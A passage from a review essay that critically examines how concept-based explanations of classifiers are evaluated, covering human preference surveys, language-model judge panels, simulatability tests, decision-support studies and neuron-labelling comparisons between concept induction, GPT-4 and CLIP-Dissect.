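The survey compared PCBM-ReD with LaBo, which selects from phrases that GPT-3 wrote about each class, and with a version of PCBM-ReD that skips the ratings. Gong and colleagues circulated it internally and received 39 responses. Each volunteer saw ten images from five datasets, covering everyday objects, food, human actions, birds and flowers. Each image came with the predicted class and the top concepts from one of two methods, drawn at random from the three. Volunteers rated three statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement):

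- The concepts are features that one can identify by sight.
- They describe the image faithfully.
- There is a clear causal relationship between them and the prediction.

PCBM-ReD had the highest overall scores on these statements, and Gong and colleagues report that the differences between all pairs of methods were statistically significant. They give the average scores only in charts, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage is. LaBo scored higher on food. They attribute this to a vision-language model struggling to describe a processed dish without naming it, while a language model can list ingredients and cooking methods.

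Phrases written without images can be false or describe things that aren't visible. In a sample question from the survey, the explanation for a correct "foxglove" label included two phrases about things nobody could see in a photograph: "used in medicinal teas and tinctures" and "is also known as the hollyhock", which is also false.

Still, the survey is weak evidence that people prefer concepts because they were discovered in the classifier. DeepSeek-V3 was told to rate concepts highly if they were visually identifiable and distinguished the classes. The volunteers then judged whether the concepts were visually identifiable and linked to the prediction, so PCBM-ReD's concepts had already passed a test much like the one in the survey. Gong and colleagues credit the ratings with removing unrelated concepts and enabling the full method to beat the others. A fairer comparison would put LaBo's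 phrases through the same filter.

The comparison also doesn't separate the source of the concepts from the quality of the models that wrote them. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was given no images, while PCBM-ReD used two models from late 2024 and descriptions of real photographs. A current model given photographs of each class, but no access to the classifier, might have done just as well.

The sample was also small. Each volunteer saw two of the three methods, so only about 13 people would have seen both PCBM-ReD and LaBo. The survey included only images with correct predictions, which leaves out the cases where an explanation is most useful. It used the words "faithfully" and "causal", but volunteers had no way to find out what the classifier had computed. They could judge whether the concepts fitted the image and whether the label seemed to follow from them.

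The filter may even hide part of what the classifier does. DeepSeek-V3 is instructed to avoid "shortcut features such as unrelated background". If CLIP's activations help the classifier recognise a bird by the branch it sits on, the filter could remove a discovered feature for branches because it looks like a bad reason. The volunteers would then see a more sensible explanation. They would also see only a small part of the sum, because each question in the sample survey lists three concepts, while Gong and colleagues searched for the best number of concepts per image from 650 upwards.

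Other results in the paper do suggest that discovering concepts in the classifier has an advantage. With the same selection procedure, discovered concepts gave higher accuracy than concepts from a language model or from WordNet. Accuracy also fell when the concepts came from a network other than the classifier's, as one would expect if discovered concepts capture something particular to their network.

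None of these five studies asked the same participants to judge concepts from people, a knowledge base, discovery and a language model on the same task. Barua and colleagues covered all of these except discovery. Gong and colleagues asked people to rate discovered concepts and a language model's concepts, but used only accuracy to compare discovered concepts with those from people and from WordNet. Their survey asked people to rate three phrases for a single bird, while the 2024 vote asked people to choose the better description of eight bakeries, so the results can't be combined into one ranking.

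Barua and colleagues' questionnaire could also include a list of concepts discovered in a network trained to recognise the same scenes. Somebody would first have to name these concepts. If GPT-4 did that, participants would partly be comparing GPT-4 with itself.

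## What do tests of comprehensibility measure, and can models replace human judges?

Most of the participants described so far voted for an explanation, rated it, or tried to name its concepts. They didn't have to use the explanation to predict what a classifier would do or to make a better decision. Tests of both kinds exist, but they need many participants, so researchers have started giving several of these tests to language models. This raises the question of whether the models' answers match people's.

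### Four kinds of test

| Test | What participants do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | choose the better of two explanations | people find the explanation more convincing or more relevant | whether it describes the classifier |
| Agreement on a name | name a concept from examples | people see the same pattern | whether the classifier uses that pattern |
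| Simulatability | predict the classifier's output | the explanation contains usable information about the outputs | whether the classifier reaches them in the way described |
| Decision | do a real task with the classifier's help | people decide better with the explanation | why they decide better |

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a classifier's output after reading explanations of it. Suppose the explanations show that a classifier relies heavily on shelves to recognize bakeries. A participant who understands this should predict that it will label a photograph of a small library "bakery". Someone who ignores the explanations and gives the correct label will still match the classifier whenever it is right. The test therefore needs many photographs that the classifier gets wrong, and a comparison group that sees no explanations.

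### A panel of models that scores explanations

CBX-Bench, which Karadag and colleagues published in August 2026, uses language models to score the explanations of concept bottleneck models. To check whether the scores match human preferences, the team first collected people's votes on three models: the label-free model, VLG-CBM and the newer CBM-Suite. They used 100 images from each of three collections, which covered birds, everyday objects and scenes. Comparing every pair of models on each image gave 900 comparisons. Three people judged each comparison, giving 2,700 judgments in all, and most of the judges were students.

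The participants saw the image, its correct class, and each model's prediction with its top five concepts. They picked the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Karadag's team counted both of the "equally" answers as ties. All three raters agreed on only 283 comparisons (31.4%). Two of the three agreed on another 508, and all three differed on the remaining 109. If they had chosen among the four options at random, all three would have agreed about 16% of the time. The votes therefore reflect some shared judgment, but by these counts two randomly chosen raters gave the same answer only about half the time.

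The judges on the panel are five fairly small models that accept both images and text: two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from InternVL. Each gives an explanation a score from 1 to 9. The panel's score for one explanation is

q = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 5) / 40

The lowest possible sum is 5 and the highest is 45, so q runs from 0 to 1. Scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6 add up to 32, which gives q = 0.675. A bottleneck model's score on a dataset is the average of q over the 100 images.

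The judges score each explanation separately because they were unreliable when they compared two directly. When Karadag's team swapped the order of the two explanations, the judges changed their answers in 17.2% to 33.2% of comparisons, depending on the model.

To check the panel against people, the team ranked each image's three explanations by score and counted how many of the pairwise human preferences the ranking matched.

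| Human votes used | Panel | Best single model | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear preferences only | 70.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Preferences and ties | 56.9% | 57.5% | 34.9% |

The panel clearly does better than chance, but its advantage over a single model disappears when ties count. This is probably because the panel adds up five scores, and two explanations rarely get the same total, so it nearly always picks a winner. A single model often gives two explanations the same score, which counts as an error when people preferred one of them. Much of the panel's lead on clear preferences may therefore come from breaking ties.

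The 70.7% also leaves out many of the harder cases. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 99 of the 300 images, apparently those with a clear human preference in all three comparisons. Where people were unanimous, the panel matched 83.3% of their preferences, but that figure could come from as few as eight images, with 20 of 24 comparisons matched. Karadag's team also chose this panel from 21 options by testing them against the same votes, which tends to inflate the chosen panel's score. The effect is probably small, since the same panel scored 67.3% on both of the shorter rating scales they tried.

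They then used the panel to score five bottleneck models, two of which were not in the human study.

| Model | Birds: score | Birds: accuracy | Objects: score | Objects: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% | 0.74 | 75.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% | 0.55 | 73.2% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% | 0.55 | 81.6% |
| Label-free model | 0.49 | 74.3% | 0.50 | 72.0% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% | 0.37 | 84.1% |

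V2C-CBM is the most accurate model on objects but has the lowest explanation score, so a developer who picked a model by accuracy alone would get the explanations the panel rates worst. But on scenes, where Karadag's team scored only three models, the models ranked in the same order on accuracy and explanation score, although their explanation scores were within about 0.02 of each other.

These scores measure how convincing an explanation looks. The instructions list "Concept Faithfulness" as a criterion but define it as whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". The judges see only the image, the classes and the weighted concepts, so they can't check how the model produced them. Karadag and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't prove an explanation is fully faithful.

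### Language models as simulated users

Predicting a classifier's outputs seems better suited to automation, because each prediction is either right or wrong. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as the participants in a test of this kind. The classifiers they explained read text. One of them, for example, predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The test has three phases:

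1. The simulator, meaning the language model that takes the user's place, reads a description of the task. It may also see the most important concepts for each class.
2. It reads example texts with the classifier's predictions, and may see which concepts contributed to each.
3. It predicts the classifier's output for new texts. It gets no explanations in this phase, because they could reveal the answer.

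The score is the share of new texts on which the simulator and the classifier agree, whether or not the classifier is right.

Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. They compared five ways of extracting concepts from a classifier's activations, and a sixth that treats every neuron as a concept. Non-negative factorisation came first and beat having no explanation in 65% of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis shared second place, and single neurons came fourth. Principal component analysis and the closely related singular value decomposition ranked below having no explanation. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments.

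They also tested two ways of describing a discovered concept. One lists the five words that activate it most. The other uses o1, an OpenAI model, to generate possible labels with example sentences, then picks the label whose sentences activate the concept most. The word lists did better overall, so a label written by a language model isn't necessarily more useful than a list of words.

Poché and colleagues did not check any of these rankings against people. They cite earlier evidence that language models' results in such tests correlate with people's, but acknowledge there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

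The simulator can also succeed without using the explanations. When the prompt contained the real class names, explanations did not reliably change GPT-4o-mini's score, apparently because it classified the texts on its own. Poché and colleagues therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", and the explanations then clearly helped.

Some of the same researchers later found that hiding the names creates a different problem. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the test with newer simulators and added an explanation consisting only of the predicted class's name. If the classifier labels a biography "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". This contains no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, and it is redundant when the class names are visible. But when the names were hidden, it beat all the real concept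 methods, because the simulator could learn from it that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and then classify the texts itself.

Removing the exact class name wouldn't solve this, because a synonym also reveals the label. GPT-4's list for the bakery photographs began with "bakery shop", so it would probably do well in such a test.

The follow-up also shows that the simulators make little use of explanations when they can see the class names. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. With only the task description and class names, and no explanations, the main simulator scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have predicted the classifier's wrong label on more than 40% of the texts that the classifier got wrong. A similar score with explanations would therefore not be enough to show that they helped.

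Very different explanations could also get the same score. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Both scored 0.712 on average. Explanations helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the suspicion that simulators mainly rely on what they already know.

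Poché and colleagues recommend using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, adding the class-name explanation as a baseline, and trying several simulators. These steps would make the test harder to pass for the wrong reason, but they wouldn't show that the same explanations help people and language models.

### Can a description reproduce the concept?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, score a concept by whether a description in words is enough to recover it. Their text classifier, ECO-Concept, discovers 20 concepts during training. For each concept it gives every word in a text an attention value between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the word belongs to the concept. The scoring works as follows:

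1. GPT-4o sees the ten texts with the highest attention values for the concept and either summarises it or reports that it has no clear meaning.
2. GPT-4o-mini uses the summary to mark the matching words in other texts, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The program takes the difference between each mark and the attention value, squares it, and adds up the results. A smaller total means that the description captures the concept better.

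As an invented example, suppose a concept gives the words "golden", "yellow", "tastes" and "sweet" in a beer review attention values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. If the summary is "the beer's colour", GPT-4o-mini should mark the words 1, 1, 0 and 0, for an error of 0.06. If the summary is "pleasant qualities", it might mark them 1, 0, 0 and 1, for an error of 1.66.

ECO-Concept then continues training to reduce this error, giving more weight to the concepts that most affect its predictions. If GPT-4o can't identify a meaning for a concept, training pushes that concept's attention values towards zero. The language models therefore change what the classifier uses as well as how people see it. This could make the classifier easier to understand, but it also pushes the classifier away from any useful pattern that GPT-4o can't describe.

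Sun and colleagues checked the language models against people by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with GPT-4o's summaries and GPT-4o-mini's markings. The average rating was above 4 on all seven datasets. This is encouraging, but people can easily agree with a reasonable summary when they have no alternative to compare it with. Participants also judged markings only for concepts that GPT-4o had classified as meaningful, so those ratings could not show whether it had wrongly rejected others.

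In another test, 24 participants tried to predict the classifiers' outputs on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. The table shows how often they were right and how confident they felt on average. ECO-Concept also did best in a separate intruder task.

| Explanation | Beer: correct | Beer: confidence | News: correct | News: confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
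| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Explanations can help people predict a classifier's output while making them less confident. With Concept-Shap's explanations of news articles, for example, accuracy rose by 7.5 points while confidence fell from 4.44 to 3.80. If a study used only one of these measures, its conclusion about the method would depend on which one it used.

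ECO-Concept had the highest accuracy, but its lead is small. Three people answered each question, so 98.3% and 96.7% on the beer reviews correspond to 59 and 58 correct answers out of 60. More importantly, participants saw the explanation for the same text whose label they had to predict, including how much each concept contributed to the classes. They may have worked out the label from those contributions without learning anything about the classifier in general. ConSim withholds explanations in its final phase to prevent this.

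### Do concepts lead to better decisions?

People usually want an explanation so they can decide whether to rely on a prediction. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this in two studies. In one, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 classified photographs as one of two similar species of sparrow.

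Each participant worked in one of four randomly assigned conditions. Some worked alone, some saw the label predicted by a concept bottleneck model, and some also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. The rest could change those concepts and see how the prediction changed. The concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails, and "white throat" and "striped chest" for sparrows. Each participant classified ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

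| Support | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts did not make people significantly more accurate overall than the label alone in either study. The model was right on 80% of these items, so someone who always followed it would have done almost as well as the participants who saw concepts. One result suggests that concepts helped people notice the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

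Being able to change the concepts helped people classify sparrows but not emails. They classified sparrows correctly 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Participants mostly changed concepts that were wrong, but they missed many other wrong ones. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones.

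About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows from 83% to 86%, which is only just significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). The remaining participants may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But motivation might matter more for examining an unfamiliar bird carefully than for judging a familiar kind of email.

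They conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people engage with them. This is plausible, but the sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and also had clearer concepts, so the studies can't show which difference mattered. On the sparrow task, people were more confident when they could change the concepts than when they had no support, but their overall trust in the model was no higher than with the label alone. Those who changed concepts rated the model lower on one question, about whether it could outperform a novice.

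Both studies took their concepts from existing annotated datasets, and Bogani's team chose sparrow photographs that clearly showed all six concepts. A list taken directly from a language model would probably be harder to use.

### What happens when people correct a language model's concepts?

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested concepts from a language model, but with simulated experts instead of people. They generated pictures of robots whose body parts determine, by a known rule, whether they are "Glorps" or "Drents". They trained bottleneck models on several lists of concepts and measured accuracy before and after correcting uncertain concept predictions. The simulated expert was right 80% of the time on each concept. The last column shows results when a language model made the corrections from the picture.

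| Source of concepts | Before correction | Perfect correction | Simulated expert | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| What annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |

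An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%, because the two types of robot were equally common. Perfect corrections made the bottleneck model more accurate than the ordinary network when it used the true concepts, but less accurate than before when it used the language model's concepts. With those concepts, the language model's own corrections took accuracy below the level of guessing. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the bottleneck model's concept scores to yes or no without correcting anything. Most of the loss therefore comes from discarding extra information in the scores, not from wrong corrections.

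The annotators' list lacked some types of foot that appeared on 40% of the test robots. Correction couldn't supply these missing concepts, so even after perfect correction the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

The benchmark also shows why average accuracy is a poor way to choose a replacement for a human expert. On the two lists that benefited from correction, the language model and the simulated expert were both right about roughly 80% of concepts. But the simulated expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible improvement, and the language model's only 11%. The language model made most of its mistakes on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

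A separate test measured how much routine work a model could take over. The model checks whether a Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It must be 99% accurate on the boards it decides, and it passes the rest to a person. The work saved is the share of boards it decides minus the average share of concepts the person checks.

With clear images, an ordinary network could decide 2.6% of boards at this standard, while a basic bottleneck model could decide 79.8%. When a person could check up to three concepts on each board the bottleneck model left undecided, it decided 84.0% and saved 81.9% of the work. Checking every concept on those boards raised the share decided to 88.5% but lowered the work saved to 74.5%, because the extra checks took more effort than they saved. Skirzyński and colleagues caution that their simplified tasks may overestimate such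 savings on real data.

### When a language model both writes and judges

The language model that judges concepts may be the same one that wrote them, or a closely related one, as in the method of Jiang and colleagues. If judges favour text that resembles their own, such a method will look better than it is.

There is good evidence of this bias in other tasks. *Inside the Unfair Judge* lists it among several known faults in language-model judges, along with a preference for longer answers.

 

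*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) also cites several studies in which such judges disagreed with human raters. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later work linked the bias to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to whether the judge's own model family wrote it. Using a judge from a different company may therefore reduce the bias without removing it. The bias also varies by model and dataset. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), models tended to prefer their own explanations of why a text was biased, but Llama 3.1 70B showed no such preference on two of the four datasets, and DeepSeek-V3 showed none on the other two.

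*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews studies of chatbot answers and similar text, and concludes that well-prompted language-model judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, are more cautious, noting that the judges' preferences have systematic biases and can diverge from human ones. Success with chatbot answers may not carry over to concepts, because a judge also has to check whether a concept, such as a striped chest, is visible in the photograph.

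Using a panel of judges from different model families is a sensible precaution. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which several small judges chosen this way matched human ratings better than one large judge did. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses language models to rate discovered concepts and measures how well the judges agree with each other, but judges can agree because they share a bias. Even a very consistent judge can be a poor guide to human opinion. In another study that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

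Human checks are more informative, provided they cover the kind of explanation the judges will score. CBX-Bench's human study did not include CaBM, the model the panel ranked first on both birds and objects. CaBM derives its concepts from image captions, and the panel may like caption-style phrases more than people do. Three of CaBM's four developers also worked on CBX-Bench. The ranking may still be right, but a few hundred human comparisons that include CaBM would test it.

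None of these studies measured whether a language model favors concepts that it wrote itself. This would be fairly easy to test with the human votes that Barua and colleagues collected, because models from OpenAI and other companies could vote on the same lists. If the OpenAI models chose GPT-4's lists more often than both the other models and the human participants did, that would be direct evidence of self-preference.

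## Do the concepts people prefer match what the network's neurons respond to?

People preferred GPT-4's concepts to ECII's as descriptions of photographs, but that doesn't show which concepts better match what a network's neurons respond to. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used both sources, and a third called CLIP-Dissect, to label the neurons of an image classifier. They conclude that concept induction (ECII) does best, which would mean that the concepts people prefer match the neurons less well. Their tables only partly support this conclusion. Concept induction produced a larger number of distinct labels that passed their test, but GPT-4 produced a passing label for more of the neurons.

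### Three ways to label a neuron

Dalal's team trained the classifier, a ResNet50V2 (a standard design for image recognition), on ADE20K photographs of ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, kitchens, highways and skyscrapers. It labelled 86% of the validation photographs correctly. The team studied its last hidden layer, which has 64 neurons, because neurons near the output tend to respond to whole objects, while earlier ones respond to lines, textures and colours.

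They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded each neuron's highest activation. Fourteen neurons never activated. For each of the other 50, the positive examples were photographs that produced at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, and the negative examples were those that produced at most 20%. Each source then had to name what the positive photographs have and the negative ones lack.

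ECII searched its class hierarchy using the object tags of both sets, and the description with the highest coverage became the label. Some labels combine two classes, such as "shower stall" and "cistern".

GPT-4 also worked from the tags. The prompt asked for the top three "classes of objects or general scenario" that distinguish the positive photographs. The negative tags were too long for the prompt, so GPT-4 received the tags of only one negative photograph per class. According to Barua's summary of her doctoral research, the team then picked one of the three suggestions at random.

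CLIP-Dissect labels neurons without using tags. CLIP scores every candidate word against every photograph, and the method labels a neuron with the word whose scores most closely follow the neuron's activations across the same photographs (*CLIP-Dissect*, 2022). Dalal's team used the 20,000 most common English words as candidates.

### One neuron from start to finish

To check a neuron's label, the team searched Google Images for it and ran the results through the network. They used 80% of the images for a first test and the rest for a second. In the first test, they counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images activated the neuron.

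ECII labeled neuron 1 "crosswalk". The search returned 233 images, and 186 of them went into the first test. The neuron activated for 165 of those 186 (88.7%), which confirmed the label. The table also shows how often the neuron activated for images found with the same source's other labels.

| Source | Label for neuron 1 | Images of the label | Other images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept induction | crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
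| GPT-4 | street scene | 92.1% | 29.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | restaurants | 32.1% | 33.9% |

The second test, a Mann-Whitney U test, checks whether the label's images activate the neuron more strongly than other images do. It ranks all the activations together and tests whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. Of the 47 remaining crosswalk images, 43 activated the neuron. The average activation was 4.17 across all 47 and 0.67 for the other images, a difference far too large to be chance.

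The crosswalk images that failed to activate neuron 1 were mostly computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky. Some images that did activate it showed roads but were not search results for "crosswalk". This fits GPT-4's label at least as well as ECII's. Most pictures of crosswalks also show streets, so the test can't establish whether the neuron responds to crosswalks or to streets. Distinguishing them would require pictures of streets without crosswalks, and perhaps close-ups of painted stripes.

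Testing ECII's labels requires new images, because the labels all fitted the original photographs almost perfectly, with coverage of at least 0.961 for every neuron. "Fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.990, but only 5.7% of new fire hydrant images activated its neuron, and "paper towels" with "jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but no new images of them activated theirs. Coverage is a weak measure here because there were far fewer positive photographs than negative ones.

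### Why the published counts differ

Dalal and colleagues published the comparison again in their 2026 journal article, with the same data and some further analysis. The two papers and Barua's summary give several different totals, mainly because some count neurons and others count different labels. Counting directly from the published results for each neuron gives the following:

| | Concept induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
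| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons with a label | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 27 | 8 |
| Neurons that also passed the second test | 19 | 25 | 8 |
| Different labels proposed | 46 | 22 | 19 |
| Different labels confirmed | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| Different labels that also passed the second test | 18 | 14 | 5 |

Concept induction has 20 confirmed neurons but only 19 different labels, because "skyscraper" applies to two neurons. "Building" failed the second test, which leaves 18 validated labels. The journal article correctly gives 18 in one place but gives 19 in another.

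For GPT-4, all three papers report 12 different labels after the second test, apparently by subtracting two failures from 14. The total should still be 14, because the two labels that failed, "living room" on neuron 14 and "urban street scene" on neuron 31, both passed on other neurons. The failure on neuron 31 also looks like a misprint, since the published p-value is 0.164 but the z-score of −2.4 corresponds to 0.016, which would pass.

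### More labels or more neurons?

Dalal and colleagues count distinct labels and argue that repeated ones add no new insight. This makes sense if the aim is a varied vocabulary for describing the layer. But several neurons may respond to bathrooms, and then "bathroom" is the correct label for each. Counting neurons is a better way to measure how often a source describes a neuron correctly, and by that count GPT-4 leads 27 to 20.

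Both sources had a confirmed label for 16 of the neurons, GPT-4 alone for 11, and concept induction alone for four. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12% of the time. The neuron counts therefore don't establish that GPT-4 is better, but they don't support the claim that it is worse either.

Concept induction also led in the number of different labels confirmed because it proposed more of them. It proposed 46 for the 50 neurons, more than twice as many as GPT-4. The test confirmed 41% of them, compared with 64% of GPT-4's.

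One of the papers' comparisons counts neurons for concept induction but distinct labels for GPT-4. It reports 14 highly relevant concepts for concept induction and 10 for GPT-4, where "highly relevant" means that at least 90% of the label's images activate the neuron. Counting neurons for both gives 14 for concept induction and 19 for GPT-4.

Some of the labels counted as different overlap in meaning. GPT-4's confirmed labels include both "kitchen" and "kitchen scene", and ECII's include both "road" and "road, car". Merging such pairs would lower both totals.

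### Were the sources on equal terms?

GPT-4 had less information than ECII about the negative photographs. The random choice among GPT-4's suggestions may also have discarded better labels, whereas ECII was represented by its highest-ranked answer. Both differences probably made GPT-4's results worse than they could have been.

Testing more than the top answer for each neuron would also have improved ECII's results. For neuron 50, its top answer, "night table", failed because it activated the neuron for only 66% of its images, but "pillow", another of its top three, did so for 99%. When Dalal and colleagues considered all three answers in the journal article, they listed confirmed labels for 23 neurons. That is still fewer than GPT-4 had with one suggestion per neuron, though a fair comparison would test all three of GPT-4's suggestions too.

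CLIP-Dissect's poor result is partly due to its word list. It could only choose single words, and its choices included "municipal", "file" and "Mississauga", a city in Canada. A list of objects and rooms might have worked much better.

GPT-4 may have done well because it tends to name the scene, which is also why people liked its lists. The team trained this network to recognise scenes and examined the layer just before its output, where neurons are likely to separate one scene from another. GPT-4's confirmed labels include "bathroom", "bedroom", "kitchen", "dining room" and "living room", all names of the network's classes.

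Such labels can be accurate without explaining much. For neuron 8, GPT-4 proposed "bathroom" and ECII proposed "shower stall, cistern". The neuron was activated by 98.8% and 100% of the images for those labels, respectively. Learning that a "bathroom" neuron helps the network recognise bathrooms is close to circular, while we would at least learn what in the room matters from "shower stall". But images of shower stalls usually show bathrooms, so this test can't confirm the more informative label.

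No one asked people to judge the neuron labels. People in the preference study compared descriptions of pairs of scenes, so the two studies used the same concept sources for different tasks. A direct test would be to show people the images that activate a neuron, ask which label they prefer, and check whether the preferred labels also do better on new images.

### A low bar for confirmation

Almost any label will be confirmed for a neuron that activates for almost everything. Neuron 43 activated for 95.5% of the images for ECII's label, "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), and for 85% of the other images. GPT-4's "outdoor urban scene" and CLIP-Dissect's "highways" were confirmed for the same neuron. In a later analysis, it activated for 99% of mountain images.

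The confirmation test also seems to count even very weak responses as activation, which makes this worse. The captions of the published tables define "activate" as exceeding 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the journal article repeats most of the same percentages in a column for any activation above zero. The typical values also fit the above-zero definition. For neuron 29, for example, about 80% of the other images counted as activating it, although their median activation was less than half that of the label's own images.

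The second test catches some of these cases, but it only requires the label's images to activate the neuron more strongly on average than other images do. In that test, other images still activated neurons with confirmed ECII labels 57% of the time on average, and neurons with confirmed GPT-4 labels 49% of the time. Both rates are high for labels meant to describe what a neuron responds to. The difference between them may not mean much, because the other images were not the same for both sources.

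Image search also introduces errors. Barua acknowledges that Google's results don't always show the concept and says the evaluation method is still under development. A label can fail because the search returned drawings or products on a white background, when the network learned from photographs of whole scenes. Combined labels are especially prone to search errors, since a search for "manhole, left arm" has to find both in one picture.

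### Finding the concepts in the whole layer

Dalal's team also tested whether each concept can be detected from all 64 neurons together. They used two kinds of classifier, one with a flat boundary, as in concept activation vectors, and one with a curved boundary.

| Source | Concepts tested | Mean accuracy, flat boundary | Mean accuracy, curved boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept induction | 69 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
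| GPT-4 | 21 | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 91.6% | 92.6% |

GPT-4 comes last here. Vague names such as "indoor home setting" (67% with a flat boundary) and "outdoor urban scene" (73%) lower its average, while "eyeglasses", "bicycle" and "toilet brush" all exceed 96%. Participants in the preference study also voted against GPT-4's vague list for the beauty salon, so people's preferences may match the network's responses on this point.

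The differences between sources are only weakly significant. Two of the six pairwise tests had p-values below 0.05 (0.031 and 0.049), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. Dalal and colleagues also report an average of 96% for concept induction when they count only its 22 most accurate concepts, to match the number from CLIP-Dissect. But this compares the best third of concept induction's concepts with all of CLIP-Dissect's, and removing the weakest concepts would raise any source's average.

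High accuracy in this test doesn't show that a label fits its neuron, either. The 69 concepts are single terms, many of them split from combined labels, and the team included them whether or not they had been confirmed. Pictures of fire hydrants almost never activated the neuron labelled "fire hydrant", yet the concept could be detected in the layer with 92.5% accuracy. The network had no fire hydrant class, but these pictures evidently produce a distinctive pattern of activations, which can happen even if the network has never used fire hydrants to recognise anything.

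### Several neurons for one concept

All these labels are based on the assumption that a single neuron has a single meaning. Dalal and colleagues say in the journal article that information is probably spread across groups of neurons, and they tested some groups. The table shows how often four neurons associated with skyscrapers activated together.

| Neurons that must all activate | Skyscraper images | Other images |
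| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Requiring all four members of the group misses about a fifth of the skyscrapers but removes most of the false alarms. This is good evidence that the group carries more specific information than any one member. The team did not run this analysis for GPT-4's labels.

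They propose using such false-alarm rates as error margins, so that users can judge how far to trust a label. For example, neuron 62 is labeled "buffet", and it exceeds 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without a buffet. They take this to mean that when the neuron passes that level, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases.

The share of wrong detections depends on how common buffets are, as well as on how often the neuron responds to other photographs. Suppose that 10 photographs in 1,000 show a buffet and all 10 push the neuron above the threshold. About 123 of the other 990 will also push it above the threshold, so more than 90% of the detections will be wrong.

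The rates also vary between collections of images. The team paid workers to complete the tags of 1,050 ADE20K photographs and measured the rates again. Many were lower than on the Google images, but at this threshold the rate for "buffet" doubled to 25.8%, and the rate for "crosswalk" rose from 6.8% to 16.4%. An error margin measured on search results may therefore be far too low for the street scenes where someone would use it.

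### Newer checks

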